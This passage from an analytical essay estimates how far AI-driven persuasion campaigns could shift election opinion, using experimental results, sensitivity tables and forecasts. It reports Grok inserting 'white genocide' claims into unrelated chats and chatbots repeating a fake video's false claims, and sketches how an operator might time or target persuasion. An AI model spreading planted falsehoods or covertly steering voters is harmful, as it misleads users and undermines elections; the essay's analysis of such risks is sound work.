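The same calculation shows why the 2016 survey of Twitter users doesn't contradict the chatbot experiments. If the 10% of users who received nearly all the troll posts had been as persuadable as people who talk to a chatbot, the trolls would have shifted the vote among Twitter users by about 0.1 points, far too little for that survey to detect.

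### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the case with 10% reach and an effect of 3 points, which gives a shift of 0.1.

| Input | Low value | High value | Shift, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 1% | 60% | 0.01 to 0.6 |
| Effect on those reached | 1.5 points | 14 points | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| Share that persists | 14% | 60% | 0.04 to 0.18 |
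| Share not cancelled | 50% | 100% | 0.05 to 0.1 |

The 60% reach is the share of people who heard the hidden argument in an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, who ran the chatbot platform themselves. The lowest figure for persistence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who recontacted their participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, leaving 14% of it. The 50% figure for opponents is a guess.

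Reach matters most because it is the most uncertain factor. Its high value is 60 times its low one, compared with about nine times for the effect and four times for persistence. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that exposure varies much more than persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

Multiplying all the high values together, which gives a shift of 5 points, would be a mistake because campaigns that reach more people usually get less attention from each of them. The hidden argument for or against basic income reached 60% of its audience but moved the average person by only about one point out of 100, even at the end of the eight weeks, before the effect had much time to fade.

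An operator could try to sustain the effect by talking to the same people repeatedly. Suppose each conversation adds 3 points and a third of the total survives each month. With one conversation a month, the total just after the latest one climbs towards 4.5 points (3 + 1 + 0.33 and so on). If the last conversation is on the eve of the election, the shift at 10% reach is 0.45 points instead of 0.1.

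Velez and colleagues found no such build-up. Across seven weekly surveys, the estimated effect stayed between −0.02 and 0.02 SD, with no clear trend. In the final survey, it was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the previous 24 hours and 0.06 SD among those whose conversations had done so in the previous week. These groups weren't formed at random, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the effect of passing mentions may fade within days. If so, an operator might do best to save its effort for the last few days before the election, when election adverts and news are also heaviest.

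**Newer models.** The average effect was 9.4 points in the large 2025 study and about 14 in 2026. Even if better models explained the whole difference, the same proportional improvement on candidates would raise the shift only from 0.1 to 0.15 points. Reaching 15% of voters with the older models would do the same. For policies, the ten-month follow-up gives a more direct figure: if a campaign gave 10% of voters the same conversations, the shift ten months later would be 0.19 points. With human persuaders it would be 0.04 points, based on a remaining effect too small to distinguish from zero.

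**A small electorate.** The number of voters isn't in the formula, but it affects what share of them an operator can reach. Five thousand conversations would cover 0.005% of a country with 100 million voters, but half of a town with 10,000. Most of the town probably wouldn't want to talk, though. If 10% did, and the effect on a local subject was 10 points, the shift would be 0.33 points. If each scale point is worth one percentage point, that is about 33 votes, which could decide a council seat.

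On **an obscure ballot measure**, the effect might also be 10 points or more, and few opponents may reply. At 10% reach, a 10-point effect shifts opinion by 0.33 points if a third of it lasts, or by 1 point if the contact comes just before the vote. But ordinary leaflets also work on ballot measures, and delivering them to one home in ten, without any fake accounts, would produce a shift similar to the lower figure.

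An operator who controls a chatbot or social network already has an audience. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed immediately because it was so obvious. The campaign by Velez and colleagues was better hidden, but it changed the hypothetical vote on basic income by only about one percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

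A chatbot's owner could wait for users to ask about politics, but that may not happen often. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week, or 6.5 million over ten weeks. Even if every question came from a different voter, those voters would be about 4% of the 155 million or so Americans who voted in 2024, and the shift would be 0.04 points. The estimate of weekly questions comes from an AI marketing firm and could be much too low.

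The owner of a social network controls its feed, which no outside operator can do. This is a stronger tool because people see the feed whether or not they ask a question. Switching to X's algorithmic feed moved people's opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD, or 3 points if opinions have an SD of 25. If a fifth of voters used X and responded in the same way, the average among all voters would move by 0.6 points.

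If many personas also persuade people by making a view look common, this consensus effect must be added to the first effect in the formula. At 10% reach, a consensus effect of 3 points would double the shift to 0.2, and one of 10 points would raise it to 0.43. No experiment has reliably measured this effect for strangers' accounts on a real platform.

More importantly, opinions may spread from person to person. Suppose that for every ten people the personas move, those ten move another five by the same amount, who then move two or three more, and so on. The total approaches 20 people. If every ten people move nine others, the total approaches 100. If they move ten or more, the total keeps growing until there is no one left to persuade. A small change in this rate can therefore affect the estimate more than everything else in it, which is why the swarm argument is hard to dismiss. But the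 effect of a good advert or newspaper article could spread in the same way, and if political opinions were normally this contagious, we would expect small campaigns to transform elections much more often.

### What forecasters and researchers expected

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Part of this has come true, since by 2026 AI was more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations, but the prediction about strange outcomes is too vague to check.

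The World Economic Forum went further in January 2024, ranking AI-powered misinformation as the most severe threat facing the world over the next two years, ahead of war, as the Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* notes. Those two years included wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, so the ranking looks badly wrong in hindsight. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects did not appear. Both had already said in 2023 that the fears were exaggerated, so they were partly judging their own prediction, but Meta also found only a modest effect on its platforms.

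In a survey cited by Simon and Altay, 79% of AI researchers were also concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. That figure doesn't show how large an effect they expected. Someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster has good reason to be concerned, but still thinks it probably won't happen.

On a related question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, forecasters gave a 15% probability that OpenAI would rate one of its models a "High" risk for persuasion, before any safeguards, by the end of 2025. OpenAI had rated earlier models "Medium", but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework, so it stopped publishing the rating that the question depended on. None of these forecasts estimates how many points a campaign would move opinion.

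### What should change the estimate?

The most useful new evidence would be about reach. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, discusses a network of 200,000 accounts that X took down. X could count how many real people read and answered accounts like these. The estimate for a typical campaign should rise about tenfold if a tenth of a country's voters had regularly talked to them, and fall if the accounts mostly talked to each other.

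Operators may also get around the shortage of attention if chatbots repeat their claims. In October 2026, someone published a fake video that accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. A persona's post might reach a few hundred people, but a chatbot can repeat the claim to anyone who asks, and many people trust a chatbot more than they trust a stranger. If chatbots routinely repeated such claims, a campaign's reach and effect could both rise, though a single case doesn't show that this has become routine.

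The estimate should also rise if an experiment that randomly assigned whole communities found that personas changed members' private opinions, especially if the change spread to people who never saw the personas. It should fall if the same experiment found no change and was large enough to detect a shift of half a point. If the typical effect lasted three months with little fading, the estimate would roughly triple, because the calculation assumes that two thirds of the effect disappears.

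The formula's estimate should depend little on changes in what people talk about, so it could be zero even for a campaign that succeeds in changing the subject. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russia's operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead aim to change the subject of conversation. Warren and Linvill study Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories about President Zelenskyy, and have tracked the stories from social media into Google searches.

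Measuring the shift directly would be very difficult. A researcher would need about 1.9 million people in each group to distinguish a measured change of 0.1 percentage points in vote share from zero. AI can also now fill in online surveys without being caught, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. If voters are evenly split but 2% of the answers in a poll come from AI respondents that all favour party A, the poll will show A on 51%. That one-point error is ten times the shift that an extremely successful campaign might produce in a presidential race, and an operator could create it without persuading any voters.
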